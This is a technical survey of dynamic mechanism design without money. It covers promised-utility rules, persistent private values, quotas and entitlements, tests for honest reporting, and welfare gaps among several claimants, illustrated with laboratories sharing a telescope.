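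These odds apply only from the best starting promise, which is about 0.35. An agent that started with 0.30 would have about a 3% chance of being served for ever. An agent ends up with every future unit if its starting balance exceeds the discounted total of the charges it would incur by taking every high-value unit for ever. This total averages 0.36 with a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so a small difference in the starting balance changes the odds a lot.

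If the agent happens to have few high values early on, its balance therefore grows until it gets every unit, even those worth less than they cost. If it happens to have many, it uses up its balance and gets nothing later, however valuable the good becomes. In the hospital example, a patient who had often needed the nurse would eventually ring and nobody would come.

Despite this ending, the planner's expected payoff at the start is about 0.055 a round, close to the first best of 0.06, because roughly nine-tenths of the discounted weight falls on rounds before the ending. In the distant future, the planner earns 0.02 a round if it serves the agent for ever and nothing if it cuts the agent off. The average is 0.008, less than the 0.02 it would earn by always supplying the good without asking.

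### Why money reverses the order

A planner who wanted only efficiency could set a fixed price, so a seller who wants profit is a more useful comparison. Battaglini's *Long-Term Contracting with Markovian Consumers* studies a buyer whose value also switches between high and low but tends to persist. The seller can vary both price and quantity, and the sale becomes more efficient over time.

The seller initially supplies less than the efficient quantity to a buyer who reports a low value. This makes a low report less attractive to a high-value buyer, so the seller can charge that buyer more. Once the buyer reports a high value, the seller supplies the efficient quantity in every later round, even when the value is low again. Reducing those later quantities would not make a high-value buyer any less tempted to report a low value in the first place, so it would only reduce the surplus from which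 the seller profits.

If the buyer has reported only low values, the shortfall still shrinks towards zero. After t low reports in a row, it is proportional to

((P(high next | high now) − P(high next | low now)) / P(low next | low now))^(t − 1).

If each value has an 80% chance of persisting, the fraction is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. By the tenth round, the shortfall is about 7.5% of its original size. If values were independent, it would disappear after the first round. The shortfall shrinks because the buyer's value today is less useful for predicting its value in more distant rounds, so the seller can charge in advance for almost all the benefit of efficient supply. This efficiency doesn't necessarily benefit the buyer. As δ approaches 1, Battaglini's seller captures nearly all the surplus, and the buyer's average utility approaches zero.

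Unlike promises of future allocation, money can settle a debt immediately without changing who gets the good, and it lets one side pay for future benefits before learning how much they will be worth. Without money, the planner makes the efficient choice for as long as possible and encourages honest reports by promising more or less of the good later. Eventually, the planner can keep these promises only by supplying the good when that is inefficient or withholding it when supplying it would be efficient.

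Guo and Hörner also consider a planner who can pay the agent but can't charge it. If the planner counts these payments as a cost, it uses them only when c − l is at least l. In the numerical example, compensating the agent for a low-value unit would cost 0.4, while supplying that unit would waste only 0.1. The planner would therefore pay nothing and use the same rule as before.

### Why the agent isn't always impoverished

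In Thomas and Worrall's insurance model, almost every agent ends up poor. Myerson (2025) explains this result with a simpler version in *Credit Market Conditions for Mass Enrichment or Impoverishment*. A risk-averse peasant farmer has an income of either 0 or 2 each period, with equal probability. A lender who cares only about average returns could take 1 after a good harvest and give 1 after a bad one, leaving the farmer with a steady income of 1. Without credit, the farmer would trade the risky income for a steady income of only 0.76.

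If the lender can't observe the harvest, however, the farmer can claim that a good one was bad. To discourage this, the best contract requires the farmer to give up some future wealth in exchange for help after a bad harvest. The farmer's wealth falls on average every period and eventually falls without limit, even though this contract is the best the farmer could get from a single lender that must break even.

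Under both this contract and Guo and Hörner's rule, the loss from giving the agent one more unit of utility is a martingale. The two end differently because the limits on that loss differ. In Guo and Hörner's example, the planner's loss is −W′, which starts at zero and can range only from −1/6 to 1/4. If the agent were certain to be cut off, the average final loss would be −1/6, but a martingale's average must stay at its starting value, so some agents must end up at the other extreme.

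In the insurance model, the cost is the wealth needed to raise the farmer's utility by one unit. It is always positive. It is close to zero for a very poor farmer, because a little wealth then makes a great difference, and it grows without limit as the farmer becomes richer. A martingale with no upper limit, like this cost, can fall to zero almost every time while its average stays the same, because a few very large values offset the many small ones. Similarly, a gambler who keeps staking everything on a fair coin will almost certainly be ruined, although the gambler's average wealth never changes.

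The models differ economically because the value of money to the farmer depends on how much the farmer already has, while in Guo and Hörner's model another unit of the good is always worth either h or l. The agent in that model also can't do worse than getting no units or better than getting every unit. Myerson finds that if the farmer has an inalienable right to borrow from and invest with competing lenders, the farmer's prospects reverse and wealth almost surely grows in the long run. At the outset, the farmer would still prefer the contract with a single lender because it protects better against current risks.

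### The temptation to start again

When the planner has cut the agent off, both would gain by starting again. The agent's expected utility would rise from zero to about 0.35, and the planner's payoff from zero to about 0.055. The planner would also like to start again after promising the agent every future unit, but the agent would refuse, because its expected utility would fall from 0.52 to about 0.35.

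The planner would have trouble getting honest reports if agents expected it to replace empty accounts. An agent with almost nothing left in its account would claim a high value every time, to empty the account and get a new one sooner. The original rule therefore depends on the planner committing to an exclusion that both sides would later want to reverse.

The planner can avoid this problem by never letting the promise fall so low that both sides would want to start again. Guo and Hörner explain that the rule otherwise works much as before, but the promise stops at this floor and can rise again instead of falling to zero. The promise can still reach its maximum and stay there, so after a long enough run of low values, an agent will be served for ever.

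A planner that can commit may still prefer to suspend the agent rather than exclude it. Below a promise of 0.12, the planner can deliver everything it owes in high-value rounds, and waiting does not reduce its expected payoff, so it can withhold the good for a few rounds while the promise grows with interest, then let the agent claim a unit again. After a claim at 0.12, the promise falls to about 0.099 and takes about four rounds without supply to recover. Guo and Hörner use such suspensions when the agent is a borrower who could default, with the lender stopping loans when the promise is very small and resuming them once the borrower has enough to lose from defaulting.

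Repeated suspensions leave the planner no worse off than permanent exclusion, but the planner and agent can still both want to start again. At a promise of 0.12, the planner expects only 0.02 a round and the agent 0.12, so both would prefer a new account. Monetary transfers can remove this problem. Battaglini shows that under a simple condition, the buyer and seller never both want to change the seller's best contract, even when the buyer's values are highly persistent.

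## Private values that persist over time

A laboratory tracking a fading supernova needs the telescope tonight and will probably need it tomorrow too, while a laboratory between projects may have little use for it all week. Economists call this tendency *persistence*. Promises of future allocation work well when an agent with a low value today can expect an average value tomorrow. If the low value is likely to last, each future unit is worth less to the agent, so the planner must promise more units to get the agent to give up today's unit.

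### Two rounds with persistent values

Guo and Hörner's two-round example, with values of 3 and 1 and a supply cost of 2.25, also shows how much the planner loses when values persist. The first-round value is still equally likely to be 3 or 1, but the second-round value now equals it with probability κ. An agent with a value of 1 in the first round expects the second-round unit to be worth κ × 1 + (1 − κ) × 3 = 3 − 2κ.

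Under a quota of one unit, the planner gains 0.75 if today's value is 3. Otherwise the agent waits, and the planner loses an average of 2.25 − (3 − 2κ) = 2κ − 0.75, so its expected payoff is

1/2 × 0.75 − 1/2 × (2κ − 0.75) = 3/4 − κ.

The best rule again offers a low-value agent just enough to make it wait, which is now a chance of 1/(3 − 2κ) of getting tomorrow's unit. The planner's loss shrinks in the same proportion, and its expected payoff becomes

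1/2 × 0.75 − 1/2 × (2κ − 0.75)/(3 − 2κ) = (6 − 7κ)/(12 − 8κ).

| Chance κ that the value stays the same | Worth of tomorrow's unit to a low-value agent | Chance of tomorrow's unit for waiting | Planner's payoff, quota of one | Planner's payoff, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 62.5% | 0.05 | 0.172 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 71% | not worth offering | 0.071 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | – | not worth offering | not worth offering |

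If values were public, the planner would earn 0.75 for every κ, so the whole decline comes from having to reward honesty. The quota stops being worthwhile at κ = 3/4 and the best rule at κ = 6/7, above which the planner does better by supplying nothing.

The planner must know κ to use the best rule. Suppose the planner assumes that values are independent when κ is 0.8. It offers a 50% chance of tomorrow's unit, which is worth only 0.7 to a low-value agent, so the agent claims a high value and takes today's unit. Overestimating κ does less harm, because the agent still reports honestly and the planner only gives away more than it needs to. Under the quota, the agent reports honestly at any κ below 1.

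When κ is 1, the planner can't use future allocations to learn an agent's value. An agent that values every unit at 3 and one that values every unit at 1 rank all plans the same way, since both prefer whichever plan delivers more units after discounting. The planner must therefore either always supply the good or never supply it, as with a single allocation.

Persistence is harmful because it makes future values resemble today's. If the agent's value instead alternated between high and low, the planner could offer the agent a choice between all the odd rounds and all the even ones. An agent with a low value today would choose the set that starts tomorrow, provided that δ exceeds the ratio of the low value to the high one, and the planner would achieve the first best.

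### An entitlement to consecutive units

With many rounds, the planner must also decide when to deliver what it has promised. Suppose each value has an 80% chance of persisting from one round to the next:

| Rounds from now | Expected worth of a unit if today's value is 3 | Expected worth of a unit if today's value is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.36 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 2.08 | 1.92 |
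| 10 | 2.01 | 1.99 |

A single promised utility is no longer enough to describe what the planner has promised, because the same plan is worth different amounts to the two kinds of agent. The planner must instead track two numbers, the utility the agent will get if its next value is high and the utility it will get if that value is low. Two numbers are enough if the values follow a *Markov chain*, meaning that the odds of each value depend only on the value just before it. In that case, once the agent knows its next value, its earlier values don't help it predict later ones.

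The planner can't deliver some pairs of promises. It can't promise everything to an agent with a high value and nothing to one with a low value, for example, because both would report a high value. Guo and Hörner show that, for a given utility to the high-value agent, the low-value agent gets the least when the planner supplies units as early as possible and the most when it supplies them as late as possible. The optimal rule uses only the pairs that early supply would produce. The planner can therefore express each pair as an *entitlement*, a number of units that the agent may claim in consecutive rounds without reporting its value.

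Each round, the entitlement falls by one and the agent may claim the current unit. If the agent passes, the planner adds units to the far end of the entitlement, just enough to make a low-value agent indifferent between taking the current unit and getting the extra ones. This calculation assumes that the agent would then claim all its units in consecutive rounds. An honest agent instead waits for high values, which is how the planner benefits.

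With the values in the table and δ = 0.95, the entitlement changes as follows. A fraction is the probability of getting one more unit.

| Entitlement now | After claiming | After passing | After passing, if values were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.84 | 9.84 |
| 20 | 19 | 20.42 | 20.42 |

Persistence raises the compensation for passing by more than 40% when the agent has one unit left, but hardly at all when it has ten left. By the time the agent reaches the tenth unit, its low value today will barely affect how much it values that unit. The planner therefore adds units at the far end. A low-value agent expects its value to rise over time, so distant units are worth more to it before discounting, and the planner also loses less by supplying them.

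Once the agent is entitled to 72 or more units, the planner can't add enough to compensate it for passing, because all the future units it isn't already entitled to would be worth less than today's unit. An agent that passes then gets every future unit and some chance of today's. As with independent values, the agent eventually gets either every unit or none.

Under this rule, the order of the agent's reports affects how much it is still entitled to. Suppose the agent is entitled to two units and has one high value and one low value in the next two rounds. If it passes and then claims, it is left with 0.68 of a unit. If it claims and then passes, it is left with 0.75, because the replacement unit comes sooner, when the agent's value is still likely to be low. A quota of two units would leave it with one in either case, whereas the entitlement rule adjusts the total to what the agent has just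 revealed about its future values.

When values are more persistent, the planner adds more units to the entitlement after each pass, so it reaches one of its two endings sooner and the efficient phase is shorter. In Guo and Hörner's numerical example, the planner's payoff falls as persistence rises. Persistence can make either ending more likely, and the simple formula that gives their odds when values are independent no longer applies. The planner has to know the two values, δ, and the exact probabilities of moving between the values, because all of these affect how many units to add.

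### Agents whose preferences never change

*Discounted quotas* (Frankel, 2016) adapts the ordinary quota to an unlimited number of rounds. A discounted quota fixes the expected number of times each action will occur, with later occasions counting for less. Frankel describes a setting in which the best contract is a menu of such quotas.

The key assumption, as Guo and Hörner explain, is that the agent reports on changing circumstances that affect only the planner's payoff. The agent may privately know from the start how costly each action is to it, but those costs never change. It is therefore indifferent between any two plans with the same discounted total of each action, and the planner can use its reports to decide the timing. In Guo and Hörner's own model, by contrast, the agent cares whether it gets a unit in a high-value round or a low-value one, and the planner gains by letting the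 total vary.

When the agent's preferences never change, a fixed total is still necessary, no matter how persistent the circumstances are. *Dynamic delegation with a persistent state* (Chen, 2022) shows this with a company that allocates resources to a division over two periods. The division's manager always wants more resources. Headquarters wants the allocation to match a target that depends on conditions only the manager can see, and its loss is the square of the gap between the allocation and the target.

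In the second period, the manager would make whichever report brought the most resources, so that period's allocation can't depend on the second report. The first report can affect how resources are split between the two periods but not their total, because otherwise the manager would make whichever first report brought the largest total. Headquarters can therefore use the manager's information only to decide when to hand over a fixed total.

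This can lead headquarters to allocate less today when today's target is higher. In one of Chen's examples, the target is e^θ, where θ starts as a draw from a standard normal distribution and then changes by another such draw. If θ starts at 0, the target is 1 now and 1.65 on average in the next period, and headquarters allocates 1.86 and then 2.51. If θ starts at 1, the targets rise to 2.72 and 4.48, but headquarters allocates only 1.30 now and 3.07 later. The total is 4.37 in both cases. A higher starting θ raises the future target more than the current one, so headquarters saves more of the total for the next period.

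*Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders* (Margaria and Smolin, 2017) shows that a similar method can work even if the planner can't commit. Each period, a planner gives an indivisible resource to one of two regions. The resource's value to society in each region is 0 or 1, with equal probability, and these values persist. Each region's representative only wants to get the resource as often as possible.

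Testing how often each representative reports a high value would fail here, because representatives prefer to get the resource sooner and would use up their high reports early, whatever the true values. Margaria and Smolin's planner instead follows the reports for a while, then ignores them and allocates the resource so that each region's discounted total returns to a target. Since no report can change that total, the representatives have no reason to lie. As δ approaches 1, these corrections take up a negligible share of the time, and the planner's average payoff can approach 3/4, compared with 1/2 without information. The planner can calculate the corrections because it sees who got the resource. If the representatives also cared about the values, the planner would have to rely on their reports to calculate them.

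### Testing whether reports look honest

When several agents have persistent values, each can use the others' past reports to decide when to lie. *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information* (Escobar and Toikka, 2013) shows how this makes an ordinary quota fail. Its example has two firms with changing costs, but it works equally well with two laboratories.

Suppose a night is worth 4 or 2 to laboratory A and 3 or 1 to laboratory B. Each laboratory's value has a 90% chance of staying the same the next night, and the planner requires each to report its higher value half the time. If both are honest, B wins only when its value is 3 and A's is 2. This happens on a quarter of nights, so B gains an average of 0.75 a night.

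B can do better by reporting 3 exactly on the nights after A has reported 2. B still meets its quota, and because A usually reports 2 again, B wins on 45% of nights. Those nights are worth 2 to B on average, so B averages 0.9 a night across all nights, while A's average falls from 2.5 to 2.1. If values were independent, A's last report wouldn't help B predict the next one, and the same scheme would give B only 0.5 a night.

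If the planner checked whether the two laboratories' reports were independent, B's scheme would cause A to fail. Escobar and Toikka's *credible reporting mechanism* avoids this by checking how each laboratory's reports change. To check one laboratory, the planner groups nights that have the same previous reports from both laboratories and the same current report from the other laboratory. For example, one group contains the nights when A reports 2 and the previous night's reports were 2 from A and 1 from B. If B is honest, it should report 3 on about 10% of these nights, but under its scheme it reports 3 on all of them.

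An honest laboratory is unlikely to fail, whatever the other does, because its next value depends only on its current one. If a laboratory does fail, the planner replaces its later reports with random ones that change with the correct probabilities. The other laboratory therefore faces the same pattern of reports as it would if both were honest. The planner divides time into long blocks, and a laboratory that has failed can report again in the next block.

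Grouping by the others' current reports becomes important with three or more agents. If values are independent and equally likely to be high or low, two agents could both repeat the pattern high, high, low, low in step. Each agent's reports would change at the right rate, but the two agents' reports would always match.

An agent that reports honestly can therefore secure close to its target utility. When the target is efficient and δ is close enough to 1, every equilibrium of the mechanism gives each agent roughly that utility, for the same reason as in the linking theorem. But Ball and Kattwinkel point out that the proof bounds the agents' utility without working out their strategies, so it shows little about which decisions the planner makes.

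The test also needs a lot of data. To keep the chance that an honest agent ever fails a given comparison below 5%, one formula in Escobar and Toikka's proof allows the observed frequency to differ from the expected one by up to 0.52 after 100 observations and 0.07 after 10,000. A stricter test might catch lies sooner but would fail more honest agents.

The planner must know the exact probabilities with which each agent's value changes from one to another. If it gets them wrong, an honest agent will eventually fail the test, because the permitted difference shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate. The proof also requires that agents' values change independently of each other and that every value can eventually follow every other.

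### When counting reports is enough

If only one party has private information, it cannot exploit anyone else's reports, and counting how often it makes each report may be enough to keep it truthful. *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2012) studies an expert who repeatedly advises a decision-maker when neither can commit to future behaviour.

The main example could describe an adviser and an investor. Half of all projects are good, but only the adviser knows which. The investor gets 2 from investing in a good project, 1 from declining a bad one and nothing otherwise. The adviser gets 2 whenever the investor invests, 1.5 if the investor declines a bad project and 1 if the investor declines a good one. With a single project, the adviser would always recommend investing, so the investor would ignore the advice and invest, for an expected payoff of 1.

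With many projects, the investor can follow the advice until the adviser has recommended investing, or declining, on half the projects in a block. The investor then makes the opposite decision on the rest. The adviser now does best by recommending mostly good projects. Honest advice gives the adviser an average of 1.75, while recommending the bad projects instead of the good ones would give 1.5. The investor's average rises to nearly 1.5. If the investor departs from the rule, the adviser stops giving useful advice for good, which makes the investor's promise to listen credible. (The adviser was better off being ignored, with a payoff of 2.)

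The same method works when good and bad projects tend to come in runs. The investor only needs to know how common good projects are in the long run. Renault and colleagues prove that more elaborate tests can't produce any other equilibrium payoffs if the chance of moving to a given state is the same from every other state. This condition always holds with two states, and also when the state stays fixed until a random shock redraws it.

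When the condition fails, checking how reports change from one round to the next can detect lies that counting them misses. In another of their examples, five states form a ring, and the state moves to one of its two neighbours each round. The expert gains by reporting state 0 as state 1 and state 1 as state 0. Each state still appears equally often in the reports, so a count can't reveal the lie. But when the true state moves from 0 to 4, reporting 4 would mean an impossible jump from 1 to 4. If the decision-maker ignores the expert from then on after any such jump, a patient expert can be kept honest, as long as the gain from lying is small enough.

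Checking each pair of successive reports isn't always enough either. Hörner, Mu and Vieille (*Keeping Your Story Straight*, 2017) show that some lies can pass this check even though the true state follows a Markov chain. Jain (*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, 2026) studies an expert who never sees the receiver's decisions, and finds equilibria in which the only lies left to deter are those that keep the frequency of each message unchanged.

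All these results for patient agents hold persistence fixed while δ approaches 1. Renault and colleagues point out that making decisions more often doesn't have the same effect as raising δ, because values an hour apart resemble each other more than values a week apart. They also find that payoffs approach their limit more slowly when persistence is higher. Escobar and Toikka note that if values never change, some of the first best can be unattainable however patient the agents are.

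## Several claimants and the speed at which waste disappears

A planner that serves several claimants can reward one only by giving less to the others. If two laboratories share the telescope, the planner can't promise laboratory B a future night that it has already promised to laboratory A. It therefore has to track two promised utilities instead of one and check that it can still deliver both.

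### The promises a planner can keep

Suppose each night is again worth 3 or 1 to each laboratory, with equal probability, and all the values are independent. Imagine a graph with A's average utility per night on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. If values were public, the planner could reach these points:

| Nights that go to B | A's average | B's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
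| None | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Those worth 1 to A and 3 to B | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| The same nights and all ties | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| All | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The planner can also choose between these rules at random, which makes every point on the straight lines that join them reachable. These lines form the *frontier*, and the planner can reach everything below it by leaving some nights idle.

The planner can also describe each point on the frontier by a pair of weights. It multiplies each laboratory's value by its weight and gives the night to the laboratory with the higher product. Equal weights produce the flat stretch where the total is 2.5, and the tie-breaking rule determines the position along it. If A's weight is between one and three times B's, A wins every tie but still loses the nights worth 1 to A and 3 to B. If A's weight is more than three times B's, A wins every night.

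A planner who ignores reports can reach only the points on or below the straight line from (2, 0) to (0, 2). When values are private, a planner who uses reports can deliver promises at all of these points and at some between the line and the frontier.

### Using priority in ties as payment

In the telescope example, a simple rule reaches the frontier exactly. The laboratory with the higher report wins, and the laboratory that holds priority wins ties. Whenever the laboratory with priority reports 3 and the other reports 1, priority passes to the other.

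If both laboratories are honest, the one with priority averages 1.75 a night and the other 0.75, so priority is worth 1 unit a night while it lasts. It changes hands on a quarter of nights. Let D be the total discounted advantage of holding priority. After one night, the laboratory that held it still has this advantage with probability 3/4 and has the opposite disadvantage with probability 1/4, so

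D = 1 + δ(3/4 × D − 1/4 × D), which gives D = 2/(2 − δ).

Suppose a laboratory with priority considers claiming 3 when its value is 1. If the other reports 3, the laboratory wins a night it would have lost by reporting honestly. If the other reports 1, it would have won anyway, and the claim only makes it lose priority. A laboratory without priority faces the same odds, since claiming 3 wins the night if the other reports 1 and forfeits the chance to gain priority if the other reports 3. The other laboratory makes each report with probability 1/2, so honesty is best for both values if priority from tomorrow, worth δD tonight, is worth between 1 and 3 units. It is always worth less than 2, and it is worth at least 1 if δ is at least 2/3.

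For any δ of at least 2/3, truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and the laboratories get the full 2.5 every night. The single agent is eventually cut off or served forever, but here the planner never stops using either laboratory's reports.

In *Computationally Feasible Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design*, Guo (2010) credits the economists Susan Athey and Kyle Bagwell with a similar result for colluding firms. When there are finitely many possible values, breaking ties unevenly can achieve the first best once δ passes a threshold below 1. However, if values can lie anywhere in a range, two laboratories almost never tie, so the planner must find another way to reward and penalise them.

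The same thesis presents explicit mechanisms, which Guo developed with Vincent Conitzer and Daniel Reeves, that don't need ties. They replace the curved frontier with straight lines, so that one agent can give up future utility to the other at a fixed exchange rate. They guarantee 94% of the first best for two agents whose values are either high or low, 85% for two agents with any distribution of values, and at least 75% for any number of agents. Choosing among n agents at random guarantees only 1/n.

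These guarantees hold once δ passes a threshold that doesn't depend on how values are distributed, but they don't necessarily improve as agents become more patient. The folk theorem, a general result about repeated games, had already shown that sufficiently patient agents can get arbitrarily close to the first best. However, it doesn't establish how patient they need to be or give the planner a simple rule to follow.

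### Allocating by weighted value

Balseiro and colleagues give such a rule for continuous values. Suppose each laboratory's value is now spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first best gives each laboratory an average of 1/3 a night, for a total of 2/3, while a coin toss gives a total of 1/2.

Each night, the planner starts with the two current promises and raises both by the same amount until they reach the frontier. It then applies the weights at that point and gives the night to the laboratory with the higher weighted value. Equal promises give equal weights, so the allocation is efficient. A laboratory with a lower promise has a lower weight and wins less often.

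Next, the planner works out the charge for each report. With equal weights, a laboratory that reports r wins with probability r, because that is the chance that the other's value is lower. If its true value is v, it therefore gains vr tonight and pays a charge c(r). For truthful reporting to be best, the charge must rise at exactly the rate v when r equals v, so

c(v) = v²/2.

The planner had some room for error when values were either 3 or 1, but now a charge that rises any faster or slower would make some laboratories lie.

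Finally, the planner passes each laboratory's charge to the other. If A reports 0.8 and B reports 0.4, A's charge is 0.32 and B's is 0.08, so A's future utility falls by 0.24 and B's rises by the same amount. At δ = 0.99, that changes each promise by about 0.0024 a night. With unequal weights, the planner uses the ratio of the weights to convert one laboratory's charge into the other's gain. The weighted sum of the new promises is the same whatever the laboratories report, which keeps the promises as far from the frontier as possible in the worst case.

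This rule works only if the new promises are still deliverable. Suppose that the current promises lie a distance d inside the frontier. Tonight's allocation delivers utilities on the frontier, which is more than the promised average, so the planner owes less afterward. This moves the promises inward by about (1 − δ)d. Meanwhile, the charges move them sideways by an amount proportional to 1 − δ. Because the frontier curves, a sideways step of length s uses up about s²/(2r) of the available room, where r is the radius of a circle that fits inside the frontier at that point. The promises stay deliverable if the inward movement makes up for this:

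(1 − δ)d ≥ K(1 − δ)²/r, or d ≥ K(1 − δ)/r,

where K depends on the values but not on δ. For the two laboratories, r is also fixed, so the planner can start with promises whose distance from the first best is proportional to 1 − δ.

Balseiro and colleagues prove that their mechanism's welfare gap is of order 1 − δ for two agents, and that no mechanism's gap can shrink faster when the agents' values have the same continuous distribution. To prove the second result, they make the planner's task easier by assuming that one agent's values are public, and show that the gap is still at least of order 1 − δ.

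The promises still fluctuate, and eventually one becomes very small. The planner then stops using reports and gives each laboratory a fixed chance of every future night. In the simulations, this happened after an average of 409 rounds with one discount factor and 1,396 with a higher one. Until then, the allocation was close to efficient.

A quota does worse. To use one over an unlimited number of nights, the planner must divide the nights into cycles and renew the quota at the start of each. Longer cycles waste less, because the share of forced lies shrinks with the square root of the cycle's length. But in a long cycle, a rival can use up its high reports early, when nights carry more weight, and leave an honest laboratory with the later ones. To guarantee the honest laboratory close to its first-best utility, the cycles must be much shorter than 1/(1 − δ) nights. Balseiro and colleagues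 prove that the gap then can't shrink faster than √(1 − δ), and a gap of that order becomes only 10 times smaller when 1 − δ becomes 100 times smaller.

The proof of this limit covers agents with two possible values. This includes the telescope example, where the priority rule leaves no gap. The quota has the advantage that all of its equilibria approach efficiency as agents become more patient, while the result for weighted values covers only the equilibrium in which everyone is truthful.

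With more than two agents, one promise can become very small while the others remain large. Balseiro and colleagues then give the agent with the small promise a fixed chance of receiving each night and continue the weighted allocation among the rest. Their proof gives a gap of order (1 − δ)^(1/(n+4)) for n agents. With three agents, halving this bound would require making 1 − δ 128 times smaller. Balseiro and colleagues suspected that a tighter analysis could reduce the gap, and Blanchard and Jaillet later proved that a gap of order 1 − δ is possible for any number of agents with such values.

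### Why near-ties matter

Three pairs of laboratories illustrate Blanchard and Jaillet's finding that near-ties keep the welfare gap small. The table gives the loss in total utility from raising A's average slightly above its first-best level:

| Values of the two laboratories | Loss from raising A's average by 0.03 | Loss from raising it by 0.06 | Size of the welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 or 2; B: 3 or 1 | 0.015 | 0.030 | Order √(1 − δ) |
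| Both anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0067 | Order 1 − δ |
| Both 3 or 1 | 0 | 0 | None if δ is at least 2/3 |

When A's values are 4 or 2 and B's are 3 or 1, there are no ties or near-ties. To reward A, the planner must give A nights worth 2 to A and 3 to B, which wastes 1 unit for every 2 that A gains. To reward B, it must give B nights worth 4 to A and 3 to B, which wastes 1 unit for every 3 that B gains. Even the smallest reward therefore wastes a fixed share of its value.

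When the laboratories' values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the planner can start with nights on which the two values are almost equal. A small reward therefore causes very little waste, and the waste grows roughly with the square of the reward. When each laboratory's value is either 3 or 1, the planner can use nights on which the values are exactly equal and waste nothing.

The same differences appear in the shape of the frontier. When A's values are 4 or 2 and B's are 3 or 1, the first best is a sharp corner at (2.5, 0.75). A circle of radius r fitted into this corner leaves a gap proportional to r. The planner must also keep its promises a distance of about (1 − δ)/r inside the frontier. Increasing r raises the first loss and lowers the second. They balance when r is about √(1 − δ), so the welfare gap is also of order √(1 − δ).

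Blanchard and Jaillet prove that for any number of agents and any bounded distribution of values, the planner can keep the gap to at most order √(1 − δ). When values come from a finite list and some agent that matters for efficiency never ties with another for the highest value, no mechanism can improve on this order.

On a straight stretch of frontier, the promises can move sideways without using up any room until they reach the end of the stretch. Each step is of order 1 − δ, so patient agents are unlikely to reach the end before discounting makes it almost irrelevant. Blanchard and Jaillet prove that if every agent that matters sometimes ties with another for the highest value, the gap is at most of order

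(1 − δ)e^(−c/√(1 − δ)),

where c is a positive constant. When 1 − δ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the exponent goes from −10c to −100c. This is only an upper limit, and the priority rule shows that the gap can disappear completely.

Intermediate cases are also possible. Suppose the chance that switching a night's winner would lose at most η in value is proportional to η^p. For two agents, the gap is then of order (1 − δ)^((1 + 1/p)/2). If near-ties are as common as they are for uniform values, p is 1 and the gap is of order 1 − δ. In one of Blanchard and Jaillet's examples, A's value is either 0.5 or 1.5, while B's can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 but is rarely close to 0.5. Here p is 2 and the gap is of order (1 − δ)^(3/4). As near-ties become rarer still, the exponent approaches 1/2.

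With several agents, an agent doesn't need near-ties with every other agent. With three agents, for example, the planner can reward or penalise A by switching nights between A and B, B by switching nights between B and C, and C by switching nights between C and A. These links form a loop, so the planner can pass obligations around it with little waste and achieve a gap of order 1 − δ.

To use these faster mechanisms, the planner must know a lot about the distribution of values, because that distribution determines the shape of the frontier near the first best. To achieve the general limit of √(1 − δ), the planner needs only a good estimate of each agent's utility under the first best. Dai and colleagues point out that no single division of the item among agents works well for every distribution, so a standard set of shares can't replace this estimate.

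### The last night

If the laboratories share the telescope for a fixed number of nights, T, the planner has no later night on which to penalise a false report about the last one. With values of 3 or 1, that night yields at most 2 units on average, instead of the 2.5 from always giving it to the laboratory that values it most. The planner therefore loses at least 0.5 units in total, or 0.5/T a night.

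The priority rule loses exactly that much if the planner gives the last night to whichever laboratory then holds priority. That night is worth 2 units on average, so priority is worth 2 going into it. Without discounting, the equation for D gives the same value on every earlier night. Since 2 lies between 1 and 3, both laboratories report honestly until the last night. Over 100 nights, they get an expected 249.5 units out of a possible 250.

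Blanchard and Jaillet find that other cases largely follow the same pattern as before, with 1/T in place of 1 − δ. The gap is always at most of order 1/√T, and for finite lists of values without the necessary ties, no mechanism can do better. Unless the planner can achieve the first best without future rewards, the gap cannot shrink faster than 1/T, so exponentially small gaps are impossible when the agents know which night is the last.

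(Sometimes the planner needs no future rewards. If the telescope is worth either nothing or at least 5 to A, and never more than 5 to B, the planner can simply ask A each night whether it has a use for it.)

For continuous values, the gap lies between order 1/T and order (log T)/T. A rough calculation suggests where the logarithm could come from. With t nights left, tonight's charge changes a laboratory's average over those nights by order 1/t. On a curved frontier, this causes a loss of order 1/t² on each remaining night, or order 1/t altogether. Summing these losses over the whole run gives order log T. Blanchard and Jaillet conjecture that the logarithm is necessary, but the question remained open even for two agents with uniform values.

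### The price of exact honesty

A planner can reduce the gap further by tolerating small gains from lying. Blanchard and Jaillet compare their results with a mechanism by Artur Gorokh, Siddhartha Banerjee and Krishnamurthy Iyer, in which agents spend a budget of credits. When values come from a finite list, the mechanism's welfare gap is of order 1/T, but agents may be able to gain up to order √((log T)/T) a round by lying. If the planner accepts no gain from lying, the best possible gap is generally of order 1/√T.

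A quota with some slack shows why this helps. Suppose laboratory A values each night at 4 or 2, laboratory B values each at 3 or 1, and they share the telescope for 10,000 nights. The planner expects each laboratory to have 5,000 high-value nights but allows each 5,300 high reports. An honest laboratory has about a one-in-a-billion chance of running out of high reports, so if both are honest, the planner almost certainly achieves the first best on every night.

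But B could use its 300 spare reports to claim 3 on nights worth 1. It would win about half of them, gaining 150 units, or 0.015 a night. A would have got 2 units on each night B won this way, so the total would also fall by 150. If A exaggerated too, the combined loss would be about 0.03 a night. The faster rate therefore depends on agents ignoring gains of this size. That assumption may be reasonable if finding a profitable lie takes effort, but a planner who expects agents to take every advantage should use the slower rate.

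Requiring honesty to be an agent's best choice even when it knows the others' reports can waste much more value. In all the exact results above, honesty only has to be best on average over what the others might report. The priority rule fails if a laboratory can see the other's report first. If A holds priority, has a value of 1 and knows that B has reported 3, A can claim 3 and win the night without losing priority.

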